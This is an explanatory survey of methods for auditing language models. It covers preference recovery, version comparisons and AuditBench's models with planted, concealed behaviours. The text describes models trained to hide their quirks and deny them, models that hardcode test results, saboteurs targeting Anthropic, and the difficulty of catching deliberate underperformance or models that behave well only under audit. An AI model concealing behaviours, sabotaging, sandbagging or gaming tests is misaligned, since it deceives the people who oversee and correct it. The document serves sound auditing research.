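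A newer method relies less on the describing model's guesses. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, first use software to find recurring differences between the two answers in a pair. The software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then expresses the difference using about four of 32 features per pair. A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and names the feature, for example "uses emojis". Another model checks the name on 300 other pairs. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when length is held constant. This could separate length from detail in the shop's data, but only if the longer answer was not always the more detailed one.

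Movva and colleagues took the top ten features from each method on five datasets and tested how many helped predict the choices after controlling for length. Their own method had 43 of 50 such features, and Inverse Constitutional AI had 28. Some annotators had also written reasons for their choices, which Movva and colleagues' method had not used. A model matched 60.4% of these reasons to at least one feature present in the pair. It also matched 33.3% to features that weren't present, so the judge's standard for a match was fairly loose.

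### What an auditor can do with recovered rules

Auditors can use recovered rules to look for biases in the annotators' choices. Findeis and colleagues generated 400 principles from 1,000 pairs, picked out suspicious ones by hand and tested them on about 13,000 pairs. A principle favouring overly long answers matched 57% of the choices it applied to in Chatbot Arena and 58% in PRISM, but only 52% in AlpacaEval. One favouring neutrality over information matched 58% in PRISM and 41% in Chatbot Arena, so a developer who combined the two datasets would train on conflicting preferences. The researchers found no direct evidence of bias related to gender or minorities, but warn that the method can miss such biases.

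Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points in data from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Many of these refusals were appropriate, and the winning answer was often unsafe. Inverse Constitutional AI had missed this preference. Movva and colleagues then reversed the choices in up to 1,000 of the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, and used the corrected data to train a reward model, which scores answers during chatbot training. The reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (chance is 25%), and its other results barely changed.

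This correction didn't depend on the auditor knowing why people had voted against refusals. A model can learn any pattern that predicts the choices, even one the annotators didn't have in mind. The reason matters more for drawing conclusions about the annotators. In another dataset, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the users had asked, so the losses don't necessarily show hostility to the subject. A model trained on these choices might still learn to avoid the subject when it is relevant.

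Wojtowicz and colleagues check inferred preferences with the people who made the choices. In two experiments, 450 participants judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films. After each choice, some participants saw what the model would infer from it, such as a liking for emotional films, and could confirm, remove or change the inference. Using these corrections could improve predictions of choices the model hadn't seen, and participants preferred the resulting profiles. An auditor can only do this while the annotators are still available, and they rarely are for an old public dataset.

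## Describing how two versions of a model differ

Auditors often have to assess a model that has changed since someone last checked it, because the developer has updated it or a customer has fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller set of examples). Rerunning the old tests helps, but it can miss behaviours that nobody thought to test for, as happened with GPT-4o's sycophancy.

In a comparison, both versions answer the same prompts and the describer looks for differences between the answers. This filters out many trivial habits that the versions share, such as answering in English, but it also hides shared faults. If the kitchen appliance shop's chatbot gave in to customers about return deadlines before an update and still does, a comparison won't reveal it. Unlike methods that train a model to report what fine-tuning changed in it, a comparison needs only the answers, so outside auditors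 can use it on closed models.

### From sets of texts to pairs of models

In 2022, Zhong and colleagues built a describer to compare collections of text. It exposed a flaw in SUBJ, a dataset that many researchers had used to test whether models recognise subjective sentences. SUBJ's two halves were film reviews and plot summaries, so a model could do well just by recognising plot summaries.

Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, gave the describer a goal, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs, and hid half of each collection from it. Small samples contain many accidental differences, so the auditor needs to test descriptions on examples the describer has not seen. Suppose a describer reads 20 pairs of answers and could notice 1,000 traits that have nothing to do with which version wrote them. Each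 trait has a 2% chance of being stronger in the new version's answer in at least 15 of the 20 pairs, so about 20 traits will look like real changes. All of them will pass if the auditor tests them on the same 20 pairs, but on fresh pairs each will be stronger in the new version's answer only about half the time.

In one comparison, the describer found that reviews of Air Canada's low-cost subsidiary mentioned a lack of legroom more often than reviews of Air Canada itself. A model estimated the gap at 38 percentage points from the half of the reviews that the describer could see. Human raters estimated it at 16 points from the hidden half. The model's estimate was higher than the raters' for all five descriptions that Zhong and colleagues discuss in detail, probably in part because the researchers had selected descriptions that did well on the half the describer could see. The model ranked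 descriptions in roughly the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.71.

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to pairs of chatbots. Its describer, GPT-4o, reads prompts with both models' answers, five at a time, and proposes scales such as "formal to friendly". Two other models then judge which answer in a pair is further along each scale. Each judge sees every pair with the answers in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie. The program drops scales on which the judges hardly agree or the chatbots hardly differ. It then uses the remaining scales to predict which chatbot wrote which answer, and sends the pairs it got wrong back to GPT-4o to look for missed differences.

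On conversations from Chatbot Arena, these scales distinguished Llama 3 70B from GPT-4 in 80% of cases and predicted the user's preferred answer in 61%. Llama was rated friendlier, funnier and more willing to give controversial answers.

Dunlap and colleagues also ran VibeCheck on a collection of questions that both ChatGPT and people had answered. In an earlier project, 200 annotators had described how the answers differed. VibeCheck found most of the same differences, for example that ChatGPT was more formal and wrote longer answers. It missed that ChatGPT sometimes invents facts and takes questions too literally. Dunlap and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o, which wrote the descriptions, because GPT models share both weaknesses and GPT-4o may not detect its own weaknesses in another model. But invented facts are also hard to spot by comparing two answers without looking anything up.

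### Two pipelines for finding differences

Kempf and colleagues compared two ways of turning pairs of answers into descriptions. Both start from 1,000 prompts in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The first is similar to VibeCheck and relies on language models throughout:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each pair of answers and lists the differences.
2. Software replaces the models' names with a placeholder and groups similar differences. "Model A is wordier" and "Model B is wordier" therefore land in the same group.
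3. Gemini summarises each group in one description.
4. The program attributes the behaviour to whichever model most of the differences in the group named. It discards the group if that share is below 65%.

The second pipeline starts with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues used on annotators' choices. A separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, reads the answers, and the autoencoder breaks Llama's internal activity down into features, many of which a person can name. The auditor therefore still doesn't need access to the internals of the models being compared. The program counts how often each feature is active in each version's answers and picks the features that differ most between versions. Gemini then names these features and turns them into descriptions. Kempf and colleagues had Llama read the prompt along with each answer, because the meaning of "Yes, you should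 do it" depends on whether the question was about helping a friend or hurting one.

A judge then tests the descriptions on 500 new prompts. For each pair of answers, it decides which one shows the behaviour more strongly or that the description doesn't apply, without knowing which version the description names. If it applies the description to *a* of *n* pairs and picks the right version in *c* of them, then

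$$\text{frequency} = \frac{a}{n} \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{a}$$

Earlier researchers had used a score that amounts to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A behaviour that appears in 10% of pairs and always points to the right version scores 0.1, as does one that appears in every pair but points to the right version only 55% of the time. The first could be rare but dangerous advice, while the second is little better than chance at identifying the version, so Kempf and colleagues report frequency and accuracy separately.

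Three models also rated how interesting and how abstract each description was. The fifth measure, the acceptance rate, is the share of descriptions that the judge confirms on the pairs they came from.

The pipelines did about equally well on accuracy, frequency and interest, but the one based on language models wrote more abstract descriptions and usually had a higher acceptance rate. The table gives some examples. The altered Qwen model had extra training on risky financial advice, which can also make a model give harmful advice on other subjects. The Gemini rows compare the stable release of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview version.

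| Changed version | Pipeline | Description | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered Qwen | Language model | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% |
| Altered Qwen | Language model | Gives much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| Altered Qwen | Autoencoder | Gives potentially harmful advice, often oversimplified or overconfident | 96.5% | 17.2% |
| Gemini preview | Language model | Uses tables to organise information | 96.5% | 11.4% |
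| Gemini preview | Autoencoder | Uses more pipe and hyphen characters to draw tables | 95.7% | 9.2% |
| Gemini preview | Language model | Uses clear headings and sections | 70.0% | 87.4% |

A frequency of 3.4% means 17 of the 500 prompts. An auditor who sorted the list by frequency would find the harmful advice near the bottom, far below the short answers.

Gemini 2.5 Flash both wrote and judged the descriptions in both pipelines, so it could confirm its own mistakes. Kempf and colleagues checked some results without a judge. By their count, the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9% in the Gemini preview, which is close to what the judge's frequency suggests. The altered Qwen model's answers averaged 68 tokens, down from 496 before the extra training.

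Other descriptions are harder to check this way. The description that the altered Qwen model often makes up facts had an accuracy of 71%. The judge had instructions not to use outside knowledge, so it had little evidence to judge by when the prompt didn't show whether a claim was true.

What the pipelines find depends heavily on the prompts. Both missed the altered model's hidden assumption that the user is a woman. The model made this assumption when someone asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed likely to bring it out. Kempf and colleagues collected 200 answers to each of these 57 prompts from both versions. The assumption appeared in under 7% of answers, with no significant difference between the versions. The judge was also inconsistent. Two answers about packing for Morocco advised modest clothing, "especially for women", but the judge counted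 only one as assuming a female user.

### Chance findings among many candidates

Some false descriptions will pass a test by chance. By the usual standard, a result is significant if it would turn up less than 5% of the time when there is no real difference. An auditor who tests 200 false descriptions this way should expect 10 of them to pass. Testing on fresh data doesn't prevent this, because each false description still has a 5% chance of passing.

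The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 200 descriptions, each would have to meet a 0.025% threshold, and many real but modest changes would fail. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It lists the descriptions from smallest to largest p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as strong if there were no difference. The limit for each p-value is the description's rank times 5%, divided by the number of tests. The auditor finds the last description whose p-value is within its limit, then accepts it and every description before it in the list.

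Suppose the kitchen appliance shop has ten descriptions of how an update changed its chatbot:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 | 0.200 | 0.030 | No |

The other four have larger p-values and also fail. The shop would have accepted five descriptions without a correction and only two with Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the expected share of false descriptions among the accepted ones to 5% or less, provided the tests don't depend on each other in certain ways. If all 200 descriptions in the earlier example were false, it would accept one or more of them in at most about one audit in 20.

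In their 2023 experiments, Zhong and colleagues ended up with 3,296 descriptions but could have people check only 21. They allowed an expected 10% of the findings they accepted to be false, and 13 descriptions passed. They corrected for 21 tests rather than 3,296, which is fair as long as nobody used the hidden half of the texts to choose the 21.

### Side effects of three changes

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, combined fresh test data with this correction. They produced 200 descriptions for each change to a model, in five steps:

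1. They group the prompts by subject and call each group a context. The Persona collection already has 135 categories of statements, such as agreeableness or interest in science. Software sorts TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, into 15 groups, and BOLD, a set of sentence openings from Wikipedia, into 50.
2. They split the prompts in each context into one part for proposing and one for testing. All answers to a prompt stay in the same part, since similar answers on both sides would make the test too easy.
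3. The describer, GPT-5, reads about 20 pairs of answers from one context and writes a description of up to 100 words.
4. The judge, a Qwen3 model, gets the description and one unseen answer with its prompt. Without knowing which version wrote the answer, it rates from 0 to 100 how well it fits the original version as opposed to the changed one. It rates between 80 and 400 answers per description, depending on the experiment.
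5. A statistical test checks whether the original version's answers tend to get higher ratings. Pope and colleagues apply Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% to each prompt collection and call the descriptions that pass "validated".

A description's AUC (area under the curve) measures how well it separates the two versions. It is the probability that a random answer from the original version gets a higher rating than a random answer from the changed one, with ties counting half. If three original answers get 90, 70 and 40, and three changed ones get 60, 30 and 20, the original is ahead in 8 of the 9 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC within a context uses new prompts from the group where the describer found the difference, and the AUC across contexts uses prompts from other groups. If the AUC across contexts is much lower, the difference is mostly limited to one subject.

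Pope and colleagues first tried the method on behaviours they knew. They instructed a Gemini model to answer as one of 36 personas, such as a Hindu or someone interested in acquiring power. They then compared it with the same model without the instruction, using the prompts written for each of the other 35 personas as a separate context. In every run, at least one description matched the persona. This is weak evidence, because a judge that wrongly accepted 5% of descriptions would find at least one match among 35 in 83% of runs. The average match rate is more informative, at 65% of contexts. It was only 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights, probably because the model was reluctant to adopt that persona.

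They then examined three real changes. The numbers are averages over three runs.

| Change | Prompts | Validated descriptions | AUC within contexts | AUC across contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | Persona | 108 of 135 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| | BOLD | 25.3 of 50 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| | TruthfulQA | 12.7 of 15 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Knowledge editing | Persona | 41 of 135 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| | BOLD | 37.3 of 50 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
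| | TruthfulQA | 12.7 of 15 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Unlearning | Persona | 0 of 135 | – | – |
| | BOLD | 10 of 50 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.7 of 15 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

Reasoning distillation means training a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one. In this case, Llama 3.1 8B was trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. As one would expect, the new version reasoned step by step and stayed on topic. It also referred to itself as an AI more often, supported human supervision and rejected harmful requests, which the original sometimes endorsed. Pope and colleagues suggest that it acquired these behaviours from DeepSeek-R1, whose training relied heavily on human feedback.

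Many of these differences wouldn't show up in a yes-or-no test. On statements about narcissism, the new version was only about four percentage points more likely to agree than the original. But it carefully analysed what the words meant, while the original bluntly agreed or disagreed. The description of this difference had an AUC of 0.90 on those statements and 0.87 on other subjects.

Knowledge editing changes individual facts directly in a model's weights. Pope and colleagues made ten such edits to Llama 3 8B, one of which changed the theatre director Abel Seyler's place of death to Tirana. The edits changed the model's probability of agreeing with the Persona statements by only about 1.5 points on average.

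The written answers had changed much more. The edited model often drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, turned ordinary questions into questionnaires with rating scales, and seemed more willing to justify harm or deception. When the prompt was about an actor, it often described the person as an exile or a political prisoner. That description had an AUC of 0.88 in that context but only 0.56 elsewhere.

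The unlearning test compared Llama 2 7B with a version that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The altered model left more of BOLD's sentences incomplete and gave vaguer, less accurate answers about real people and institutions. The effect was small. With an AUC of 0.59, the judge rated the two versions in the right order only 59% of the time. None of the descriptions from BOLD mentioned Harry Potter, so an auditor who didn't know about the training couldn't have learned its purpose from them.

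Pope and colleagues take the zero for unlearning on Persona as a sign that the method doesn't invent differences. It doesn't rule out small ones, though. They estimate the lowest AUC that can pass as

$$0.5 + \frac{z}{\sqrt{3N}}$$

where *N* is the number of ratings and *z* depends on how strict the test is. With 400 ratings and the strictest limit for 135 descriptions, *z* is about 3.4 and the AUC has to reach 0.60. A change with an AUC of 0.55 would normally go unnoticed. A better test for invented differences would be to compare two batches of answers from the same version, because any description that passed would then be false.

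### What a validated description can still get wrong

The judge in these tests rates answers without knowing which version of the model wrote them, and it doesn't decide whether they are good or true. Checking the ratings against a record of which version wrote each answer shows whether they distinguish the two. This protects the test from one kind of circularity, because the judge's mistakes can't easily make two versions that behave the same look different, though they can hide a real difference.

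A description can distinguish two versions of a model but misname the difference. Suppose an update makes a chatbot's answers longer, and both the describer and the judge mistake length for honesty. The description "more honest" would then separate the versions well, and the auditor would wrongly report an improvement in honesty. In the persona experiment, about 99% of contexts produced a validated description, but only 65% produced one that matched the persona. The descriptions that didn't match still had an average AUC of 0.90 within their contexts. Pope and colleagues found that they typically described related but less specific traits.

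The length of the descriptions adds to the problem. A single sentence might describe the edited model as talking about Albania, writing questionnaires and excusing deception. The judge could recognise the edited model by Albania alone, and the claim about deception would be validated too, whether or not it was true. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that a validated description may contain inaccurate claims. They also use GPT-5 to condense the descriptions into themes, such as the edited model's greater willingness to justify harm. The themes are easier to read, but nobody tested them separately.

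The number of descriptions that pass also depends on the judge. For knowledge editing, an average of 29 descriptions per prompt collection passed with the Qwen judge, 14 with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 17 with GPT-5 nano. All three judges found the most differences for reasoning distillation and the fewest for unlearning, so that ranking is more reliable than any particular list of descriptions.

An auditor can break a long description into single claims and test each one on new prompts, including some for which the likely explanations predict different answers. A program can count tables or words. For claims about honesty or harm, people should read the answers without knowing which version wrote them. Zhong and colleagues paid around $1,500 to have people check 21 descriptions, about $70 each, while Pope and colleagues spent about nine cents per description on models. At those prices, an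 auditor would probably let a model sort the full list and pay people to check the few claims that would affect whether the update is released.

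## AuditBench: descriptions graded against behaviours planted on purpose

Comparing two versions of a model can confirm the differences a describer noticed, but it can't show how many the describer overlooked. Tests with planted behaviours can reveal these misses, because the researchers know what they trained into the model and the auditor doesn't. If the auditor's report leaves out a planted behaviour, the auditor missed it, whereas the same report on an ordinary model could mean there was nothing to find.

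Researchers call these tests auditing games. In an early one, from 2025, four teams of people investigated a model that secretly exploited flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. Three teams worked this out. But a team can only play once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models with planted behaviours and had a language model audit them, since it can start each audit with no memory of the last one.

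### The 56 models

Some of the 14 planted behaviours are much more visible than others. One model flatters every user, which is noticeable in most conversations. Others behave oddly only in narrow circumstances. One favours Russia's geopolitical interests in discussions of policy, one invents citations when someone asks for sources on AI safety, and one gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

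Each behaviour appears in four models, because Sheshadri and colleagues combined two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to admit it. They started from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and had it play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. They also made a set of models from the smaller Qwen 3 14B, but their main results are for Llama.

The transcript-trained models learned their behaviour from 6,000 conversations, half showing the behaviour and half ordinary. The document-trained models learned from 40,000 invented documents describing fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had behaved this way.

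After this stage, Sheshadri and colleagues found that transcript-trained models confessed to their behaviour on about 9% of test prompts that probed for secrets, and document-trained models on about 51%. The 9% is surprising because those models had only seen examples of the behaviour, whereas other researchers train models to give such self-reports on purpose. To make the models hide their behaviour instead, Sheshadri and colleagues trained half of them to imitate answers from which another model had removed the confession, a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They trained the other half with KTO, which also penalises the original confessions. With KTO, the confession rates fell to about 1% for transcript-trained models and 2% for document-trained models.

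The models still showed their planted behaviours after this training. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each model in 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour, and a model judge scored the responses. All 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than ordinary Llama did.

### One audit from start to finish

One AuditBench model was trained on transcripts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and says only good things to Anthropic researchers. The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It is told that the model under investigation, called PRISM-4, has a planted behaviour, but not which one. The investigator can always send messages, add background instructions and continue a conversation, and in most setups it gets one extra tool.

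The investigator rarely finds this behaviour through chat alone, because the target acts normally unless the user appears to be from Anthropic. The extra tool in this audit makes the target write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A helper model prepares 20 or 100 different openings at a time, and the tool returns everything the target writes. Some of the invented users say they work at Anthropic, so the investigator poses as users from different AI companies and finds that the target favours those from Anthropic.

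Throughout the audit, the investigator keeps a log and writes a file on each behaviour it suspects. The file has to give the suspected trigger, the exact change in behaviour, supporting quotations, similar prompts that didn't trigger the behaviour, and the remaining uncertainty. This makes it close to a behaviour specification. After writing 25,000 tokens, the investigator has to cut its list to at most ten descriptions.

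Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compares the list with the description of the planted behaviour. It returns 1 if any item captures the behaviour and 0 otherwise. With the tool described here, the investigator succeeded in 14 of 16 runs.

Partial matches get no credit. According to the grader's instructions, "vague or general observations are not sufficient". A description such as "too positive" should therefore fail, because it omits who is praised. The grade for "more positive towards AI researchers" is harder to predict, and the four-level scale that Zhong and colleagues used for their text comparisons would have made such partial matches visible. *Distill to Detect* (2026) applies the same investigator to models with a hidden preference and is equally strict. A report has to name the concrete preference, such as owls, and "the model seems biased" counts as a failure.

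AuditBench grades each description strictly, but an investigator can submit nine wrong descriptions alongside a correct one without penalty. Success rates therefore reflect missed behaviours but not false descriptions. They may also include some lucky guesses. An investigator that submitted the same ten guesses every time, without ever contacting a target, would score 21% if three of them matched behaviours in the set. This matters little when comparing tools, since lucky guesses help all of them, but it makes the investigator look better than it is. Grading each list against a different model's answer key would show how much lucky guesses raise the score.

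Claude models also wrote much of the training data, investigated the targets and graded the results. The answer key limits the circularity, because the grader only has to compare two texts and needs no other information about the target's behaviour. The grader could still score descriptions too highly when they are phrased the way a Claude model would phrase them. People could check for this by grading a sample of the lists themselves.

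### Success by tool and by training method

Besides having the investigator write the user's messages, Sheshadri and colleagues tested two other ways of getting unusual output from a target. In text completion, the target continues a piece of raw text, such as the start of a letter, outside the chat format. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the target's reply and the target continues from there. The investigator can write the prompts for these techniques itself, or a helper model can produce them in batches.

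Another tool provides summaries from Petri, an open-source auditing agent that holds its own conversations with the target. The investigator sees the 50 conversations Petri's judge rated most concerning or bizarre. Honesty steering shifts the target's internal activity in a direction the researchers derived from pairs of honest and dishonest answers.

| Extra tool | Audits that found the behaviour |
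|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user messages or prefilling, with the investigator's own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |
| Prefilling, with batches of prompts | 51.6% |
| User messages, with batches of prompts | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with batches of prompts | 58.0% |

The investigator ran 896 audits with each tool, 16 on each of the 56 models. The three techniques that made no difference when the investigator wrote the prompts were the best three when a helper model wrote them.

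Success rates differed widely between training methods. Text completion with batches of prompts succeeded in 86.6% of audits on document-trained models with SFT and in 82.6% on those with KTO. Its overall average of 58% implies that it succeeded in only about 31% of audits on transcript-trained models. Transcript-trained models with KTO were the hardest to audit, with an average success rate of 22.2% across all tools. On these models, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

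Five of the tools used the target's internal activity. On document-trained models with SFT, they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference on transcript-trained models with SFT, and they lowered success by three to four points on models with KTO. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *AuditBench* found this surprising, because the training against confessions had targeted only what the models say and might have been expected to leave their internals readable. Another commenter replied that the result is evidence against today's tools more than against the whole approach. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* has since reported substantial gains from a method that isolates the main direction in which training changed a model's weights, but the gains are on document-trained models, which were already easier to audit.

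Success also varied by behaviour. With chat alone, the investigator found a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but noticed in only 17 of 64 that a model deferred to users who were wrong. With Petri's summaries, it found the first in 37 audits and the second in 41. How much a second audit would help depends on how the average success rate of about 36% is spread across behaviours. It would help a lot if every behaviour had a 36% chance of being found, but would add nothing if the investigator always found the same five of the 14 behaviours and never the others. The actual results fall between these extremes. A reader of *AuditBench* who had talked to the researchers reported on LessWrong that the training against confessions had worked well for many behaviours and not at all for others, and that having ten guesses made success fairly easy.

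### The tool-to-agent gap

Full audits are expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator. They ran each tool on a fixed set of prompts and showed all the output at once to Claude Haiku 4.5, which had to name ten possible behaviours. In a separate test, a judge that knew the planted behaviour decided whether each piece of output would point an auditor towards it. Some tools did well in these tests but didn't help the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and found three main causes.

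Investigators often fail to make good use of a helpful tool. In two thirds of the audits that offered text completion without the helper model, the investigator never used text completion. Investigators with prefilling often made the target begin with words it would probably have chosen anyway. The helper model partly corrects this by making the investigator try many varied prompts.

A tool can also distract the investigator. With Petri's summaries, the investigator questioned the target about a third as often as with chat alone. In half of these audits, it used its questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to most of the planted behaviours. Honesty steering misled the investigator because it often produced confessions to faults the models didn't have. On document-trained models with SFT, Petri lowered success by 5 points and honesty steering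 by 11.

The investigator may write the wrong description even when it has good evidence. One target writes programs that contain the expected test results instead of solving the problem. A tool that reads the target's internal activity pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. Another target becomes drastically more cheerful as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy. An auditor who received only the final list would not know that the record contained the correct observation.

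Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the gap may narrow as investigators become more capable, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model. For now, anyone who wants to sell or recommend an auditing tool should test it in complete audits.

### Investigators working with people

Anthropic tested three auditing agents on planted behaviours in 2025. The first, an investigator that could chat with the target, analyse data and read the target's internals, played the same game as the four human teams and won in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. It tended to stick to its first hypotheses. When many copies worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on a new one. The second agent wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had specified, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the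 behaviour from models without it. The third held hundreds of conversations with a target and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious conversations it produced.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested this combination of agent and person. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work when used inside the company, but didn't train them to hide it. Two benign models served as controls. All five were variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with added knowledge about Anthropic. The researchers then used an internal version of Petri to question the models, with the settings Anthropic uses before a release. This produced around 2,100 conversations from about 700 starting instructions.

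Sam Bowman, one of the researchers, had two hours to decide which of five models were saboteurs without knowing how each had been trained. He plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits. He classified all five correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for the two benign models. He still saw some warning signs in the benign models that he would have followed up in a real audit. Random guessing would get all five right once in 32 attempts, or once in ten if the guesser knew that there were three saboteurs. The result is unlikely to be luck, but it comes from only one expert and five models.

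The agent alone would have caught only one saboteur. For the other two, it didn't mention sabotage in its overall report, and its average scores were similar to those for the benign models. Yet it almost always flagged the sabotage correctly in its summaries of individual conversations. It lost this information when it combined thousands of conversations, many of which showed other kinds of misbehaviour. If 20 out of 2,100 conversations score 10 and the rest score 3, the average is only 3.07. Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

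Treutlein and colleagues point out that parts of the test were unusually hard. The benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, and all three saboteurs would have stood out by their scores alone next to the released Sonnet 4.5. Other parts were easy, because the saboteurs acted openly at least some of the time and also did damage in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic. A model that just worked slightly below its ability would be much harder to catch, because each conversation might look like an honest mistake. An auditor would have to compare average performance over many tasks, which Treutlein and colleagues hadn't seen their agents do effectively. A model that recognised the audit as a test could also behave well until it was over.

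### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

Anthropic's audits of its released models have no list of known behaviours to check findings against, so the success rates above are useful only if planted behaviours are about as hard to find as natural ones. Planted behaviours may be easier to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 models with planted behaviours, ranging from 1 to 32 billion parameters, and reports that training on a single narrow behaviour leaves obvious traces in a model's internal activity. Developers normally train on varied data with many goals at once, which would leave weaker and more scattered traces of any one bias.

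The best tools in AuditBench may depend on something similar. Text completion works best on models that learned their behaviour from documents, perhaps because they continue a prompt with what they learned from them. In the audit of the model that favours Anthropic researchers, the decisive clue was a type of user from its training conversations. A model that picked up a bias from thousands of annotators' choices would not have learned it from documents describing the bias, and possibly not from conversations with a particular type of user either, so these tools might find nothing.

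Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit than ones whose faults emerged more diffusely. They respond by using several training methods. Nobody knows which method produces models most like those auditors will face in future, so a tool should have to work on models from several. This is a good reason to distrust a tool that works only on document-trained models. But all four combinations of methods in AuditBench train a specific behaviour into a model on purpose, so a tool that succeeded on all of them could still fail on a fault that nobody intended.

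Planting can also make a behaviour harder to find. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) installed the same harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, with different training methods, and audit results depended heavily on the method. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of these models. One tool for reading a model's internals showed the planted habit more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). In another set, they found a model that had learned to decide on car purchases with only a yes or no, and gave no reasons even when asked. An investigator may fail on such a model because the training damaged it.

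Wang and colleagues list AuditBench among the projects that had measured only how often the planted behaviour appears. The revised version of AuditBench measures more than this, after Sheshadri and colleagues found a fault in their own models. Many of the models trained with KTO continued past the end of their answer and invented the user's reply, which happened in about 20% of the 11,060 audit transcripts they scanned. An investigator that reported these invented replies would have been right about the target but still scored 0. The cause was a mistake in an average of 11.2% of the KTO training examples. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment, and the success rate with chat alone changed only from about 37% to 35.5%. Three retrained models kept 95.4% of the original Llama's ability to follow instructions, though some still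 invented facts or wandered off topic.

The answer key can also be wrong in the other direction, by listing a behaviour that training failed to instil. An investigator who misses a behaviour that the target hardly shows hasn't made much of a mistake. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) filtered the Qwen versions of AuditBench by how clearly each showed its planted behaviour compared with ordinary Qwen, using criteria fixed in advance, and kept seven.

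Kane and colleagues also looked for hidden behaviours that nobody had planted. They trained a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while allowing only a small share of its adjustable parameters to change. A model that already has the tendency should pick it up faster. In a large search for prompts, earlier researchers had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't, but they had found no prompts that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of those parameters free to change, Qwen's score for pretending to run code reached 64% of its score after full training, while its scores for the other two behaviours stayed at zero.

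An auditor can use this method to test a description but not to write one, because they have to suspect a behaviour before collecting examples of it. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit. Natural behaviours can be used to grade descriptions only after somebody has found them, which probably leaves out those that are hardest to find.

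## Introspection adapters: models trained to describe themselves

Kane and colleagues' method needs a suspicion, which could come from the target model itself. Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) reported in *Tell Me About Yourself* that fine-tuned models can sometimes describe a behaviour they have learned, even when their training data shows the behaviour without describing it. They called this behavioural self-awareness. Suppose the kitchen appliance shop fine-tunes its chatbot on thousands of conversations in which it accepts late returns but nobody mentions leniency. If someone then asks the chatbot about itself, it might answer, "I tend to be generous about deadlines."

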